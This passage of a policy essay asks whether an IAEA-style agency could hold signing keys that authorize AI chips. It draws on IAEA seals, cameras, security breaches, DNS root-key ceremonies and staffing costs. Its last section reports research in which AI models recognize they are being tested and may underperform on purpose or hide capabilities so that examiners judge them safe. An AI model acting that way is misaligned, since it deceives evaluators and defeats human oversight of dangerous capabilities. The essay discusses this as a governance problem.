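The traditional metal seal has no electronics. Its inner surfaces carry a unique pattern, which the agency photographs before use and checks against the photograph after inspectors bring the seal back to Vienna. Its replacement is a seal that inspectors can check on site. An electronic seal sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fiber around a container. If somebody opens the loop, the light stops and the seal records the time, so closing the loop again does not hide the break.

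Surveillance cameras have to protect the pictures they take. A digital signature shows that a picture came from a particular camera and that nobody has changed it. Encryption prevents others from viewing it. The camera also records the time, so an operator cannot submit last month's picture of a full storage pool after emptying it. If somebody opens the housing, sensors can trigger the camera to erase its secret keys, so the intruder cannot use it to sign forged pictures.

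The choice of cryptography affects who can check a device. Older systems often used one secret key for both making and checking the proof that data was genuine, so anyone who could check the data could also forge it. With public-key signatures, the kind that chips would check in Buterin's scheme, a state and the agency can share one seal without either being able to forge its records. The agency has begun to replace its older electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal ("asymmetric" refers to public-key cryptography). The IAEA says it was using the new seal at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

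An authorization key would use the same mathematics, but the key-holding agency would sign and the chips would check, whereas the IAEA checks what its cameras sign. The IAEA's private keys are therefore spread among devices around the world, and a thief who extracts one can forge the data of only that device. A thief who stole a signer's private key could forge its signature for every chip in the world. The IAEA has probably faced a similar risk only with its records of which public key belongs to which device, because anyone who could change those records could pass off a fake camera as a real one. It publishes little about how it protects them.

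Companies in member states make most of the equipment, often with government support. The German company Dr. Neumann Elektronik and the American company Canberra developed the present generation of cameras with help from both countries' support programs. According to the IAEA, national authorities that it inspects also supply some cameras for shared use and help write software for reviewing the data. The agency tests equipment before authorizing inspectors to use it, and has outside specialists look for ways to defeat it. This is essential because seals that look secure often are not. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated more than 200 types of seal, some for nuclear use, usually within minutes and with ordinary tools.

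States have the opposite worry, that the equipment will spy on them. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in Iran, destroying one of the agency's four cameras and damaging another. Iran suggested that the attackers might have hacked the cameras, and it refused for months to let the agency install new ones. The agency replied that nobody could access the cameras remotely. In December it gave Iran a sample camera to examine and agreed that Iranian security officials could inspect the new ones before installation. The recordings from the destroyed camera were never found. A government with foreign control modules inside its most valuable computers would probably demand at least as much access, and every engineer who examined a module would learn something about how to defeat it.

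The IAEA's cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems worked more than 99.9 percent of the times the agency used them in the year to mid-2025, which it credits to spare components and preventive maintenance. They helped it keep track of material in Ukraine that inspectors could not reach. The 99.9 percent figure resembles the earlier assumption that a signer fails in one week out of 1,000, but it covers only equipment. A signer with equipment this reliable could still miss a week because its staff were locked out of the building or its board was arguing.

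### Break-ins and stolen documents

In November 2012, a group of hackers calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA, and demanded that the experts call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The agency said the hackers had taken the data from an old server it had shut down some time before. Its head, Yukiya Amano, did not believe they had obtained confidential safeguards information. The theft still gave strangers a list of people to threaten or deceive, and showed that the agency had lost control of data on a machine it no longer used.

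In 2011 the Associated Press reported that the IAEA was investigating whether Iranian officials had tampered with inspectors' phones and laptops left unattended during inspections. In 2013 the agency found malicious software on computers in its public areas in Vienna, but said its own network was unaffected.

The IAEA's most serious known loss of confidential information was to Iran, a state it was investigating. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare answers to inspectors' questions. The evidence came from an archive that Israel had stolen from Tehran, so it deserved some caution, but the agency itself concluded in May 2025 that Iran had collected and analyzed its highly confidential documents. Iran's complaint that the agency leaks to Israel has no such confirmation. If a state learned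 in advance which data centers a chip agency suspected, it could put working modules back before the inspectors came.

The IAEA now keeps its most sensitive safeguards information on a network with no connection to the internet and gives staff access only to what they need. It reported in 2025 that it had assessed its information security, was continuing to find and fix vulnerabilities, and had opened internal reports on security events and looked for their causes. It understandably did not publish the details, so member states have to take much of this on trust. An agency holding AI compute keys could let auditors from rival countries test its defenses together and give the full results to every government on its board.

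The IAEA is weaker at recovering from an attack. By mid-2025 it had restored some of its systems at a backup site in Seibersdorf in several exercises, but more complete tests were still to come. In January 2026 the 17 capabilities for which it most wanted outside support included the ability to keep essential work going after a massive cyberattack or the loss of a building. An inspectorate can survive a few weeks with its computers down, but an agency that had to sign with its keys every week would need a second site ready to take over within days, and should not have to ask donors for it.

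### The people a signer would need

The IAEA's experience would cover some of a key-holding agency's work well and other parts hardly at all.

| Work | What the IAEA already does | What a chip signer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites | Sends inspectors to more than 1,300 facilities and other locations | People who can find hidden or altered hardware in a data center |
| Testing hardware | Tests seals and cameras with outside help | Engineers who can open a chip and examine its circuits |
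| Protecting keys | Manages the keys of thousands of devices | Cryptographers and guards for one extremely valuable key |
| Judging danger | Compares material and activities with declarations | People who can test the most capable AI systems |

Custodians of the internet's domain name system have more relevant experience of protecting a single key. The system's root key helps computers check that an internet address is genuine. Since 2010, staff and trusted volunteers have met about four times a year at one of two guarded sites in the United States to use the key in front of witnesses and a public video stream. At least three of a site's seven volunteers must bring a physical key or card. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed the ceremony by four days. The delay didn't disrupt the internet because the previous ceremony had produced enough signatures to last for months. An agency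 holding the keys to AI chips could not issue months of signatures in advance without losing its power to pause the chips, so a jammed lock might stop chips worldwide.

Skilled organizations can also lose keys. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. A US government review board reported the next year that the company still did not know how they had obtained the key. Microsoft could stop accepting the stolen key, but a chip agency would also need a procedure for making millions of chips accept a new one. Whoever controlled that procedure would in effect hold a second authorization key.

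The agency would find it hard to hire people who can prevent such thefts because of pay. The IAEA follows the UN's salary scale, which gives an experienced professional in Vienna roughly €90,000 to €130,000 a year, usually tax-free. Leading AI companies often pay researchers several times that, not counting shares. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, so a public body can offer somewhat more than usual. Some people also accept lower pay because they believe in the work.

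Fifty specialists at €500,000 each would cost €25 million a year, less than 6 percent of the IAEA's regular budget. But the agency would have to leave the UN's pay scale, and members might object to paying an engineer more than the Director General. The IAEA is already struggling to attract outsiders. In 2026 it said it needed to recruit people from sectors such as technology and to improve its staff's understanding of AI.

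A seven-year limit would also create a problem, because much of the staff would come from AI and chip companies and expect to return to them. Staff would have to sell their shares in those companies before joining, because a pause would make the shares fall. The agency could also pay former staff for a year or two while they stayed out of the industry. Long careers would probably be better for the few people who guard the key, with regular checks and a rule that nobody can use the key alone.

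### Does a judge have to match what it judges?

Higher pay might not be enough if the systems under test become more capable than any person. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing technology and finds that the IAEA's greatest strength does not carry over to AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, so they do not have to be as capable as the people they inspect. Rost argues that someone judging an AI system's capabilities must be as capable as the system, because a test can show that an ability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

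Rost's main evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has found that advanced models can complete cybersecurity tasks that would otherwise need a professional with more than ten years of experience. He also cites research in which models recognized, with up to 80 percent accuracy, that they were being tested. A model that recognizes a test can perform badly on purpose, and examiners who do not know its full ability may report that it is safe.

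Rost slightly overstates the contrast on the nuclear side. The IAEA had to bring in centrifuge manufacturers to judge Iraq's aluminum tubes, and Iran rejected certain inspectors because their expertise was hard to replace. AI examiners can sometimes learn about a system without matching its abilities. They can inspect its internal workings, set tasks whose answers are easy to check, or use one AI system to test another. Rost presents his wider findings as hypotheses, since he rated all six cases alone and could not separate the effects of more capable technology from those of weaker institutions. But his central point about the absence of expertise is sound, and hiring from AI companies would not fix it, because their own engineers have the same difficulty.

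One reply is that a signer need not judge AI systems, because it could apply criteria set by others, as the Director General would when releasing fuel from the IAEA's reserve. Rost describes a working example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of some AI-based devices agree with it in advance on which later changes are acceptable and which need a new review, so its staff need not judge every update from the beginning.

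Some criteria for chips would need no judgment of intelligence. Suppose that governments required a review of any training run that used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that also appears in the EU's AI Act. A data center has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice. It would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds

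or about three days. An inspector could estimate this from the number of chips, their speed and the time they had run, without understanding the model. But as training methods improve, the same number of calculations produces a more capable system, so somebody who does understand the models would have to keep revising the threshold.

The reply works for a signer that checks modules, counts chips and confirms that developers have reported their incidents. It works less well for the decision to begin a pause, because somebody still has to design the tests and recognize when a model is hiding what it can do. If a model deceived the testers, a signer who followed the criteria faithfully would still sign. The medical example has the same limit, because the devices that the US regulator had approved were mostly narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI, according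 to Rost.
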